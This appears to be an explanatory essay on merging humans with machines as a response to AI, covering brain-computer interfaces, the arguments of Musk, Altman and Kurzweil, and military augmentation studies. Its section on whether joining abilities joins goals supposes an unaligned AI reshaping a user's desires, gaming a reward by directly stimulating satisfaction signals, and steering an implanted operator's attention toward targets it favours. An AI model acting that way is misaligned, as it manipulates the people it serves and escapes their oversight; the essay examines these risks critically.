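# Merging humans with machines as a response to AI, and what remains of the human

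## What does merging a person with a machine mean?

Merging a person with a machine means coupling the two so closely that the machine takes part in the person's perception, thought or movement, rather than being only a tool. Brain implants are the best-known means, but artificial limbs, powered suits and worn displays can also bring people and machines closer together. Doctors already use some of this equipment to treat deafness and paralysis. Some technologists and defence planners expect artificial intelligence to outperform people at more and more tasks, perhaps to the point of superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field). They propose going beyond treatment and joining people to computers so that people can keep up.

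### Two ideas from 1960

The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", comes from an article about space travel, *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960). Clynes and Kline objected to sending astronauts up in a sealed bubble of Earth's air, which they compared to a fish taking a little water along when it moves onto land. They argued that the bubble bursts too easily, and preferred to alter the astronaut's body. The human body already keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady without conscious effort, and Clynes and Kline proposed building machinery into that system of automatic control. They defined a cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously", meaning a living body that depends on continuous exchange with built-in machinery to function, without the person having to think about it.

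Clynes and Kline gave blood pressure as one example. A sensor measures the astronaut's pressure, a controller compares it with the value that suits the conditions, and the difference determines how much of a drug an implanted pump releases. Experimenters had already put early versions of the pump under the skin of rats, and by 1960 some capsules could deliver a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. The aim was to free the astronaut, who would be "a slave to the machine" if staying alive meant constantly adjusting equipment. But the same article also proposed letting other people use the device to alter the astronaut's state of mind. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medication, so Clynes and Kline wanted a crewmate, or someone on Earth, to be able to trigger the dose remotely.

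Six months earlier, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had published a different idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which depend on each other but remain two organisms. In his partnership, the human would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while the computer would calculate, plot and retrieve. Licklider had kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as he had finished them. The human and the computer would communicate through screens, writing surfaces and perhaps speech, with nothing inside the body.

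The cyborg is one organism whose internal regulation is partly done by machinery, while Licklider's symbiosis is a partnership between a person and a computer that can be separated. Current proposals for merging share Licklider's aim of better thinking and often adopt Clynes and Kline's method of putting the machinery in the body.

Licklider thought of symbiosis as an interim arrangement, because he conceded that machines alone would probably come to outdo the human brain at most of its functions. Based on an estimate made for the US Air Force, he allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

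### Restoring and enhancing, adding and replacing

Augmentation is the broad term for using technology to improve what a person can do, temporarily or permanently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a study by British and German defence planners that does not represent official policy, uses a similar definition. Augmentation includes both restoration and enhancement. Restoration returns a lost function, as when a cochlear implant gives some hearing back to people who have lost it. Enhancement takes a person beyond the normal human range, as night-vision goggles do.

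This distinction doesn't depend on how advanced or permanent a device is. Laser eye surgery is sophisticated and permanent, but the planners point out that it usually only brings a person's sight up to its biological potential, whereas binoculars exceed that potential while someone is using them. The same device can also fall on either side of the distinction. In the planners' example, a brain implant might offset the effects of a stroke, help a layman perform a particular job, or make a specialist even better. This matters for reading the evidence because most of what researchers know about brain implants comes from patients, and a device that restores part of what a paralysed man lost may offer very little to someone whose hands work.

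An add-on connects something to the brain and leaves the brain intact, while a replacement takes over the work of brain tissue. One example of an add-on is NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle and Tsinghua University. According to ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026), its electrodes lie between the skull and the dura mater, the brain's tough outer membrane. Electrodes that surgeons push into the brain are also add-ons, because they don't take over the work of any tissue.

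Replacement substitutes artificial parts for brain tissue, and no working device does this. An artificial eye partly illustrates the principle. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Department of Defense, forecast that by 2050 surgeons would be able to remove an eyeball and feed data from an electronic substitute straight into the optic nerve. This would replace a sense organ and leave the brain as it was. The study group thought it unlikely that anyone would willingly give up a healthy eye, and expected the recipients to be soldiers who had already lost some or all of their sight.

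### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads brain activity to control a machine, writes signals into the brain, or does both. The term dates from 1973, but the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built what may be the earliest such system in 1964, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation*. A surgical patient used it to change slides on a screen with signals from electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement.

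The first step in reading brain activity is to record a signal. Electrodes on the scalp can record an electroencephalogram (EEG), which blends the activity of many neurons and locates it only to within a few centimetres. Electrodes can also be placed inside the skull, which requires surgery. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians by Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), puts the signal-to-noise ratio of these electrodes at about 100 times that of scalp EEG, and the finest of them can pick out a single neuron.

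Much of what the electrodes record is unrelated to what the user intends. *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* lists blinking, head movements and jaw clenching among the sources of interference in EEG. Preprocessing filters out as much of this interference as possible. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* describes a system built for the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for disabled users of assistive technology. Its software takes in 24 channels of EEG, keeps only the frequencies between 4 and 36 hertz, and removes artefacts before doing anything else.

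Feature extraction then reduces the cleaned signal to a few measurements that vary with what the person is trying to do. A common one is the strength of the mu rhythm, an oscillation of 8 to 12 hertz over the areas of the brain that handle movement and touch. About two seconds before someone moves a hand, this rhythm weakens on the opposite side of the brain. Imagining the movement has a similar effect, so a person with severe paralysis can use such a system.

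In the classification stage, a mathematical or machine-learning model, usually trained on earlier recordings, matches the measurements to a command such as "left hand" or "right hand". The output stage passes the command to a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. The user sees the result and tries again or carries on, which changes the brain activity the electrodes pick up next.

An implant can follow the same path and produce smooth movement instead of separate commands. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a 69-year-old man whose spinal cord injury had left him almost unable to move his limbs. He had two 96-electrode arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. A neural network converted signal strength, in the frequency band that reflects nerve cell firing, into velocities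 for three groups of fingers on a virtual hand. The finger positions steered a virtual quadcopter (a four-rotor drone) around an obstacle course.

To train the network, the team first asked the man to attempt finger movements in time with a hand on a screen. Later, when he controlled the virtual hand himself, they refined the network by assuming that any decoded movement away from the target was an error. That assumption is reasonable when the experimenter has chosen the target. It would be much less reliable for someone free to change her mind halfway, because "reading" an intention here means detecting brain activity that usually accompanies it, without access to the intention itself.

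Stimulation sends information in the opposite direction. A processor turns information into a pattern of electrical pulses, which electrodes deliver to a nerve or to the brain. Emanuel and colleagues describe a cochlear implant, in which a receiver behind the ear converts sound into a digital signal and an implant in the inner ear passes electrical signals to the hearing nerves. Users can still have trouble when several people talk at once. Giving the brain a kind of information it has never had would be even harder. Emanuel and colleagues expected that a soldier with an enhanced eye would have to learn what the new data meant. In 2019, they judged that two-way transfer at the level of single neurons was not yet possible.

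A device that combines measurement and stimulation can run without commands. A closed-loop device measures the body or brain and adjusts its own stimulation in response. A pacemaker does this for the heart, and Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge the argument that anyone who has one is technically a cyborg already. (Engineers also call a BCI "closed-loop" when the user watches the output and corrects it. In that case the person does the adjusting.)

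### A drone operator in four stages

To keep these distinctions apart, suppose a drone operator watches video from several aircraft and decides where each should go. Her employer augments her in four stages.

1. She wears a headset that shows an AI's suggestions, such as a route or a vehicle that deserves a closer look. She accepts or ignores them, and steers by hand.
2. An implant reads commands from her motor cortex. She intends a turn, and the drone turns.
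3. A closed-loop implant monitors her brain and, when her attention drifts, stimulates it until she is alert again. She gives no command and may not notice.
4. Surgeons replace some of her brain tissue with artificial parts that are meant to do the same work.

Stage 1 already exists and is essentially old. Licklider mentioned in 1960 that SAGE, the computer system for American air defence, suggested courses of action to its users. A headset changes where the suggestion appears, but the operator and the AI are still separate, as in Licklider's symbiosis, so she is using a machine rather than merging with it.

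Stage 2 is experimental for someone like her, although one related medical device is on the market. China's regulator approved the device, called NEO, on 13 March 2026, and a patient at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, as China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reported. The system decodes the user's intention to grasp and drives an air-powered glove. According to Bloomberg's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use*, the approval covers only adults with spinal cord injuries who retain some upper-arm function, partly because the implant has fewer channels than its rivals and sits further from the brain. Chinese outlets call it the world's first commercially approved invasive BCI, though ECNS also describes its design as "semi-invasive". Elon Musk's Neuralink began implanting its denser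 electrodes in people in 2024 but still lacked full commercial approval in the United States in March 2026.

None of this was for healthy operators, and the quadcopter in the experiment by Willsey and colleagues flew only on a screen. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes people flying a physical one with signals from the scalp, by imagining movements of the left hand, the right hand or both, or by resting. So reading commands does not strictly require an implant. The argument for giving the operator one depends on how far it would outperform both an EEG cap and her own fingers on a joystick. Whether stage 2 amounts to merging is also debatable. If the implant only carries her commands, it resembles a joystick that bypasses the hand. The more of each command the decoder supplies, the weaker that comparison becomes.

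The components of stage 3 exist separately. Some people with epilepsy have implants that detect abnormal brain activity and stimulate the brain in response, and Jain and colleagues note that researchers have tried non-invasive BCIs on patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. An implant that regulates a healthy person's attention without being asked is still hypothetical. Of the four stages, it would be the closest to what Clynes and Kline had in mind, with the feedback loop regulating thought instead of blood pressure, and it would clearly count as merging. Stage 4 is even more speculative. For now it is a thought experiment, useful because it removes the intact brain that every add-on leaves in place.

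Anyone arguing for merging has to answer two questions at each stage. Would it counter the threat from AI, and what would remain of the person? If an AI with no human attached can still do the operator's job faster and better, merging has not solved the problem that prompted it, though it may be good for other things. There is little reason to ask the second question at stage 1, but by stage 4 it is no longer obvious that the woman who signed the consent form is the one flying the drones.

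## Why do some people propose merging as an answer to AI?

Licklider expected his partnership of people and computers to last only until computers could manage alone. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the inventor Ray Kurzweil hope for something more permanent. They believe that people who join themselves to AI can keep up with it as it advances. They give different reasons, some much better than others.

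### Musk: left behind even if all goes well

Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and soon made a case for it that went well beyond medicine. In a 2017 speech in Dubai, included in Kommersant's Russian collection of his statements, *Киборги уже существуют*, he said that a fast link to the brain would help bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence. He thought it might also solve the problems of how people keep control of AI and how they stay useful once it exists. He considered the speed of the connection most important, especially from the brain outwards.

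Axios' *Elon Musk* reports a gloomier interview from 2018. Musk compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive only in small parts of the world because humans became much cleverer than other primates. He also had a political reason for wanting symbiosis, a "democratization of intelligence" that would prevent governments and large corporations from having a monopoly on it. He guessed the technology would take about a decade.

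A year later, he told the audience at a Neuralink presentation that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," according to Verdict. He thought a fast enough connection between brains and computers could at least let people advance along with the AI.

These worries call for different remedies. The gorilla comparison is about weakness, since gorillas lost their forests to humans who mostly had nothing against them. The worry about monopoly is about the people who own the AI, and an implant does little to change who owns it. If the most capable model runs in a company's data centre, the company can alter it, raise the price or cut the connection, whether the customer reaches it through a phone or through electrodes. Musk told Axios that phones and computers already add a digital layer to people's thinking, but the billions of people who have that layer haven't gained control of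 the companies that supply it.

### Altman: two species or one team

Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began his short 2017 essay *The Merge* by claiming that merging had already started. In his account, people follow their phones' prompts on what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search results determine what they think. People then improve the AI, which changes them further. Altman thought this probably could not be stopped, because scientific advances tend to happen eventually unless the laws of physics prevent them.

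Altman welcomes a merge because he expects a conflict without one. He argued that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He had said more starkly in a 2016 *New Yorker* interview, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that without a merge, either people enslave the AI or it enslaves them.

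Altman wrote that people could merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains or by all becoming close friends with a chatbot. But a friend is still separate, so the chatbot version would have to make people and AI one team without joining them together. In 2016 he described a more extreme option, uploading people's brains into the cloud, which he called the "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love.

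### Kurzweil: the next stage of evolution

Kurzweil presents merging more as a stage of history than as a defence against AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divided history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with the technology it has created, and in the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads through the universe. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers, after which the non-biological part of their thinking would grow until it was far larger than the biological part. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, when he expects merged intelligence to transform human life.

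On this view, AI is a product of human civilisation rather than another species. Kurzweil argued in the 2005 book that it would reflect human values because it would be embedded in human bodies and brains, and so would be us. Altman hopes that merging will make humans and AI a team, whereas Kurzweil thinks there would be no separate party to team up with. But Kurzweil moves quickly from the claim that AI would be inside people to the claim that it would share their values. His forecasts don't support that step, because they rest mainly on the exponential growth of computing. That growth may well make machines powerful enough, but it doesn't show that anyone can safely connect one to a living brain, or what goals the machine would have.

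### Merge Labs

Altman has co-founded a company named after the idea, Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published on 15 January, lists six co-founders: the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman, who is there "in a personal capacity". According to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), the company raised $252 million in its first funding round, the seed round, from investors including OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. Merge Labs did not disclose a valuation, though TechInformed cites reports of roughly $850 million.

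The company wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. The most ambitious current implants go only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons near each electrode, whereas ultrasound can reach many centimetres. In the founders' interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, Norman put ultrasound's resolution at a tenth of a millimetre. A block of brain tissue that size still contains many neurons, so the founders want to add proteins to the neurons that would make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Shapiro said that ultrasound could potentially change brain activity too, so the link might eventually send information to the brain as well as read from it.

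Most of this is not yet ready for doctors to use. The founders have not said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, but adds that no current therapy spreads widely enough and that treating one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The company promises to "avoid implants into brain tissue", but the first device might still require surgery because it might sit on the dura, inside the skull. Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years" and plans to start with medical trials.

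Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI's announcement describes a more natural way of using AI and doesn't mention a conflict between species. Blania came closer when he told Core Memory that such a device was as important as AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities), but his reason was that it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience. That could be a good reason to build the device, but it doesn't show that the device would keep anyone safe.

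Since the launch, Altman has described the risks of AI differently. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in August, reports that he fears people will lose control of very capable AI, and that efforts to prevent this will concentrate power in a few companies, models or individuals. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

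Musk has kept making large promises. According to Kommersant, he announced on 31 December 2025 that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) says that he "reportedly" spoke in June of "superhuman cybernetic abilities". Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has gained something much more modest. His implant reads signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor, although Vance, in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, writes of AI fused right into his brain. Moving a cursor matters a great deal to a man paralysed from the neck down, but the implant doesn't make him any better at thinking.

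### The argument in steps

Neither Musk nor Altman nor Kurzweil sets out a formal argument, but their reasoning has a common core, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI will surpass people who have not augmented themselves.
2. Nobody will stop it from doing so.
3. When separate powerful agents have rival aims, the weaker ones are in danger.
4. Merging with AI would remove either the weakness or the rivalry.
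5. So people should merge with AI.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, disputed the first premise in 2019. He told Verdict that people should play to their strengths, such as social intelligence, creativity and adaptability, which machines lacked "now and perhaps always". That claim was easier to defend before chatbots that converse and write became everyday products. The premise also only requires AI to be ahead at everything eventually, and all three men think that it will be.

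The second premise is less secure. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay sympathetic to merging, gives the practical case for this premise. Software costs nothing to copy, so a hard limit on AI would require governments to police its distribution by force, put every AI data centre under some global authority, or destroy the data centres. But Altman ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination on the merge. If governments could manage that, it isn't obvious why they couldn't also coordinate on slowing AI down. In his remarks of September 2026, Altman also treated the pace as something a company can choose. One company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors, and slowing AI down wouldn't stop it, but even a delay would allow time to try other ways of making AI safe.

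Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, rejects the third premise because he sees AI as a tool that people decide how to use. This is a fair reply to Altman's picture of a species that wants to be dominant, but AI could be dangerous without wanting dominance. Farmers who clear a forest can harm the gorillas living there without wanting power over them. Similarly, an AI with a large enough project could need land, energy or computing that people also need, and the weaker party would probably lose out. The premise is therefore plausible as a claim about risk, but not as a prediction that conflict is certain.

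The fourth premise combines two arguments that need different evidence. The argument from weakness is that a merged person would be capable enough to keep up with AI. Testing it would require finding out whether a person joined to an AI does better than the AI alone, which depends partly on how fast brains and computers can exchange information. According to Hyperdimensional, augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up, but nobody knows whether it would be enough. Erler and Müller (2025) summarise Musk's reasoning in *AI as IA*, a study of AI as a means of human enhancement, and find the details of the augmentation "much less clear".

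The argument from rivalry is that a merged AI would no longer have goals that conflict with the person's. Measuring speed can't establish this. Suppose the drone operator's stage 2 implant lets her steer twice as fast, but engineers have trained the AI that helps with each turn to follow as many vehicles as possible. She wants to stay with one vehicle until she is sure who is inside. The implant has made her less weak, but her goal still conflicts with the AI's.

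### Does joining abilities join goals?

The argument from rivalry is the more ambitious of the two because, if it is right, merging would keep people safe even from an AI that stays far ahead of any human brain. Whether merging would do that depends on what the AI was like before anyone connected it to a human.

If the AI has no goals of its own, and only stores memories or translates speech on request, there is no rivalry to remove, and merging could help only with weakness. If the AI has goals that already agree with the user's, its engineers have solved the alignment problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, and the AI would be just as friendly on a server in another country. If the AI's goals conflict with the user's, the connection doesn't determine whose goals prevail. The user might control the AI, but something other than the connection has to explain how. Or the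 AI might change what the user wants, which would end the rivalry by making the user give up their original goals.

Altman's essay contains a good example of a person and a machine becoming closely coupled without coming to share a goal, although he uses it to show that merging had begun. He describes how hard he found it to resist the algorithms on his phone, and says he became "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it. The algorithms optimized for what their creators had told them to, and for a while they succeeded.

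In reply, Strad, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who favours merging, suggests that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours more strongly than programming could. The post doesn't explain how, but Hyperdimensional offers a possible mechanism. An AI with enough data from someone's brain might be able to state her desires better than she can, and could draw on knowledge that she has never put into words. This would help with part of alignment, because people are bad at specifying what they want.

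But an AI can know what someone wants without caring about it, as a con artist does. Engineers could try to make it care by training it to produce whatever brain activity normally accompanies satisfaction. If the link can also write to the brain, though, the easiest way to produce that activity might be to stimulate it directly, whether or not the person got what they wanted.

Another possible reply is that if the AI couldn't function without the person's brain, it would harm itself by harming her, much as Licklider's wasp would suffer from the loss of the fig tree. This could work as long as the brain contributes something that the AI can't get more easily elsewhere. Even then, the AI would have a reason to keep the brain alive and healthy, but no particular reason to leave the person free.

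Proponents can also say that merging would be gradual, so people could see how each step turns out and stop if they don't like it. As a practical policy, this is the most sensible of the replies, but it assumes that people will notice the changes and still be able to stop. Altman wrote that gradual processes are hard to notice. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, worries that many people are already growing used to the push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. Hyperdimensional hopes that people will be able to opt out, but doubts that market forces alone would make this possible.

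#### A way into the brain

Merging could also make matters worse. At present, an AI can influence someone only through her senses. It can persuade, deceive, threaten or pay her, and she has some chance to think it over. A device that only reads her brain doesn't change this, though a manipulator could learn a good deal from the readings. A device that writes to her brain can bypass both her senses and her chance to think.

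If the AI that runs the drone operator's attention implant (stage 3) has the wrong goal, it could keep her alert for the targets it favours and let her attention drift when something else is on the screen. She might not notice. An intruder who took over the device could do the same. Erler and Müller list hijacking by a malicious third party among the risks of BCIs, and Verdict points out that people have already shown that pacemakers can be hacked.

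The authorised users of the link may be a problem too. Whoever designs an implant decides what it can write and when. Clynes and Kline, for example, wanted someone on Earth to be able to drug an astronaut who refused treatment.

Erler and Müller recommend security standards, and liability for manufacturers whose devices malfunction. Both would help against thieves and careless companies, as they do for other medical equipment. They are much less reassuring against a superintelligence, which by definition would be far better at finding holes in the standards than the people who wrote them. Alignment therefore has to come before any link that can write to the brain. Merging cannot replace alignment, because connecting an unaligned AI to someone's brain gives it a new way to pursue its goals.

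#### Those who stay out

Some people will refuse to merge, and many more won't be able to afford it. If premise 3 is true, merging does nothing for them. They would face the same AI as before, along with a new group of people far more capable than they are.

The futurologist Ian Pearson told Verdict that at least some humans need direct access to the same intelligence as the smartest AI. On this view not everyone has to merge, because an augmented minority could protect the rest. That might be better than no protection, but the majority would then depend on the goodwill of the augmented, which is uncomfortably like depending on the AI's. Pearson himself thinks the main risk of merging comes from "sanctimonious transhumanists", who believe they are better than others and therefore have a right to decide for them.

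People may also have little power to refuse. Erler and Müller worry most about pressure to accept invasive BCIs in the armed forces, where superiors give orders and rivalry with other armies gives them a motive to apply it. They think such pressure is less of a concern among civilians for the foreseeable future.

### Would a successful merge end humanity?

Torres objects to merging even if nothing goes wrong, arguing that a successful merge would itself end humanity. In the Truthdig article, Torres starts from Altman's description of humans and AI as two species. Torres reasons that an artificial superintelligence can't become a biological human, so the two could form one team only if humans became digital, and digital minds would not be *Homo sapiens*. Torres concludes that Altman's way of avoiding extinction is itself a form of extinction, and calls the view "pro-extinctionist".

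It isn't clear that Altman's essay commits him to this. Someone with electrodes in her brain is still a member of *Homo sapiens*, and so is someone with a chatbot for a friend. "One team" also need not mean one species, if caring about each other is what makes its members a team. (This reading creates a different problem for Altman, because if humans and a separate AI can be on the same team, people don't need to merge with it.) Altman's statements elsewhere support Torres better. Altman said in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, and he later signed up with a startup called Nectome to have it digitised when he dies. He told the *New Yorker* this year that winning means "people crazy uplevel", which Torres takes to mean that everyone becomes a disembodied digital mind, though the phrase could mean much less. So the objection applies to uploading, and perhaps to replacement at stage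 4, but not to add-ons that leave the brain in place.

Transhumanists, who favour using technology to take people beyond their biological limits, can defend even uploading as a way for humanity to continue. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that people are human because of their drive to go beyond their current limitations, so beings who left biology behind by following that drive would still be human in the sense that counts. Strad similarly argues that people who change gradually seem to be evolving rather than being replaced, but concedes that over a long enough time the difference could look trivial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk is also compatible with this view, because it refers to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than of one species.

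Much of this dispute is about what deserves to last. Torres is right about uploading if the answer is human biology, but a digital successor might preserve human values, memories and relationships if those are what matter, and the question is then whether it would. Musk seems to have moved further. In October 2026 he suggested that serving as a biological bootloader could count as success for humanity if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026). He still warns about the risks of AI, but that kind of success doesn't require anyone to merge, and it is hard to see what it offers the people left behind.

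The transhumanist answer also leaves open whether each individual would survive the change, which the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts, and whether people would consent to it. Torres points out that most people would not choose to become a disembodied digital brain, and expects the billionaires who control the technology to keep the poor out anyway. Even someone who would gladly upload herself can agree that a handful of companies shouldn't make that choice for everyone else.

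### Raising human intelligence to solve alignment

A more modest proposal is to make some people more intelligent so that they can work out how to align AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have suggested this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt to its development. They think alignment may be too hard for today's researchers, who too easily convince themselves that a flawed plan will work. Considerably smarter people might see the flaws, or at least recognise when they didn't have a solution.

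Under this proposal, the AI stays separate, and the smarter researchers try to get its goals right before anyone switches it on. The proposal doesn't depend on the idea that joining an AI to a person would change the AI's goals. The researchers would also start out with human motives, which nobody yet knows how to give to a machine. The proposal therefore needs only an easier version of the argument from weakness, because the researchers would have to be good enough to design a superintelligence safely but wouldn't have to match one.

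It doesn't depend on brain implants either. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the same institute, compared options including brain interfaces and several kinds of genetic intervention, and considered genetic methods applied before birth the most promising. Children take about 20 years to grow up and become researchers. An implant for adults would be quicker if it worked, but no existing implant makes a healthy person better at research.

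Augmenting researchers, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, has its own risks. Smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner, and an intervention strong enough to transform someone's intelligence might change her values. The most obvious difficulty is time, because someone would have to stop AI, probably for decades, before augmented researchers could help. Musk and Altman recommend merging partly because they doubt that anyone will stop it.

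## What have armed forces proposed?

Musk and Altman worry about AI itself, but defence planners worry more about another country's army, which might have better AI, better soldiers or a better way of combining them. The planners' case for augmentation is more modest, because an augmented soldier would only have to help her side win, not match a superintelligence.

The American study *Cyborg Soldier 2050* and the British-German study *Human Augmentation* make this case at length. Both contain advisers' views of what could exist by 2050 and are not official policy.

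### The Pentagon's four cases

*Cyborg Soldier 2050* came from a group that advises the Pentagon's research office on biotechnology. Over a year, Emanuel and colleagues tried to forecast what machines inside the body could do for soldiers. They began with military needs and ranked nine abilities by how much difference each would make on the battlefield if a soldier had more of it than an ordinary person:

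1. situational awareness (knowing what is going on around her)
2. strength and speed
3. imaging and sight
4. communication
5. physiology, including endurance, sleep and health
6. control of a remote "avatar"
7. attention and memory
8. learning
9. smell

From this list they developed four imagined cases. They discussed these with specialists from government, universities and industry, then held a workshop where 50 experts could vote and comment on statements about the technology's future. This is a sensible way to find out what informed people expect, but it doesn't test whether anything will work. The group also chose not to examine how scientists and engineers would develop the technology, so the dates in the study are educated guesses.

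The first case gives a soldier eyes that detect infrared and other invisible wavelengths, with software that helps her pick out targets and share them with her team. Emanuel and colleagues imagined small units using them in dense or underground cities while cut off from headquarters. They thought a version that laid data over the existing retina could be ready by 2030, long before a complete artificial eye.

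In the muscle case, surgeons place thin optical threads under the skin, and pulses of light make the muscles contract in a programmed order. This could restore movement after an injury or help a soldier move in step with a powered suit. It could also control a novice's limbs so that she performs like a professional, which would make it hard to say who is acting.

In the ear case, implants would replace parts of the middle and inner ear. They would muffle gunfire, amplify faint sounds and perhaps pick up ultrasound. The medical motive is strong, since about 10 per cent of American veterans have tinnitus. The group expected that by 2050 related implants would let soldiers communicate by imagining speech.

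The last case is a two-way link between the brain and machines. Electrodes would carry a soldier's commands to drones and weapons, and return information from them and from other soldiers. Emanuel and colleagues judged only this case revolutionary, and expected the other three to improve soldiers incrementally. Today's operators work at consoles with complicated controls and screens that can convey only so much information. With a direct link, one operator could manage more machines, and knowledge would travel faster through the chain of command. The group thought the link could eventually "dispel the 'fog' of war".

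This judgement looks odd beside the group's own ranking, which puts remote control sixth and attention seventh. To be revolutionary, the link would have to improve situational awareness, which tops the list, rather than just let people steer drones by thought. That would require putting information into the brain more usefully than a screen does, and the group admitted that writing to the brain in such detail was not yet possible.

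The judgement also reflects the group's choice to focus on machines in the body and largely set genetic engineering aside. The British and German planners included genetic engineering and thought it had more potential than brain interfaces.

Emanuel and colleagues expected special forces, pilots, drone operators and intelligence staff to be using neural implants by 2030, and predicted much wider use by 2050. They conceded that researchers didn't know whether implanting electrodes could be reversed, or how far the brain adapts to them.

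### The human as a platform

The UK Ministry of Defence study starts from what its planners call a paradox: people are central to war but also its "weakest link", because they get hungry, tired, scared and confused. The planners still wanted to keep people involved. They expected victory to go to whoever best combined the abilities of people and machines, and called augmentation the "binding agent" between the two.

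In military language, a platform is a vehicle, ship or aircraft. Armed forces monitor their platforms constantly but understand their own people much less well, which the planners found remarkable. The planners proposed treating each person as a platform with three kinds of performance. Physical performance covers strength, dexterity, speed and endurance. Psychological performance covers thinking, emotion and motivation. Social performance is the ability to see oneself as part of a group and act with it. The planners acknowledged that there is no neat division between the three.

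The model is useful for spotting trade-offs. The planners suggest, for example, that an augmentation could make a commander more intelligent but worse at dealing with people, and so a worse leader. The model also helps identify simpler improvements, such as better sleep, food and training, which the planners thought could bring large gains at little cost. They warned against using advanced technology to make up for avoidable failings. An employer who gives the drone operator too many night shifts and then offers her an implant to keep her awake would be making this mistake.

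"Platform" is still an uncomfortable word for a person, because soldiers, unlike ships, have lives after service and aren't property for an owner to refit at will. The planners did consider that some soldiers leaving the military might need surgery to remove or downgrade implants that civilian law forbids, and might find it hard to live without abilities they had come to rely on. Whether a soldier can freely agree to the implant in the first place is a separate legal and ethical problem.

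The planners charted 11 technologies to help ministries set priorities. The axes show how difficult each technology's policy questions are and how much it could transform performance, and the shading shows how mature it is. Sensors and data analysis could improve performance a lot and raise fairly familiar policy questions, and many of the other technologies depend on them. Brain interfaces and genetic modification could change more, but they are immature and much more contentious. The planners advised defence ministries to watch these two closely and be ready to act on opportunities. They saw non-invasive interfaces as a compromise.

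The chart is a reasonable guide to what is practical, but it treats ethics as a source of difficulty, like cost, when an ethical objection might be a reason not to go ahead. The planners wrote that neither ethicists nor public opinion should decide the future of augmentation, though both would be "important voices". They wanted governments to set a clear policy, and criticised liberal democracies for waiting to see how the ethical debate turned out. Campaigners at Drone Wars called the study "disturbing" in *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* (2021).

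### Upgrade the operator or remove her

The military argument for augmentation is easiest to see with a drone operator. Suppose she flies one aircraft by hand. Once the aircraft can fly itself, her employer gives her five, and later 20. She can achieve far more, but she receives more video than she can watch, and the aircraft spend much of their time waiting for her decisions. She can let them wait, which wastes their speed, or approve the software's suggestions without really checking them. If neither is acceptable, her employer must either make her better at the job or let the machines decide.

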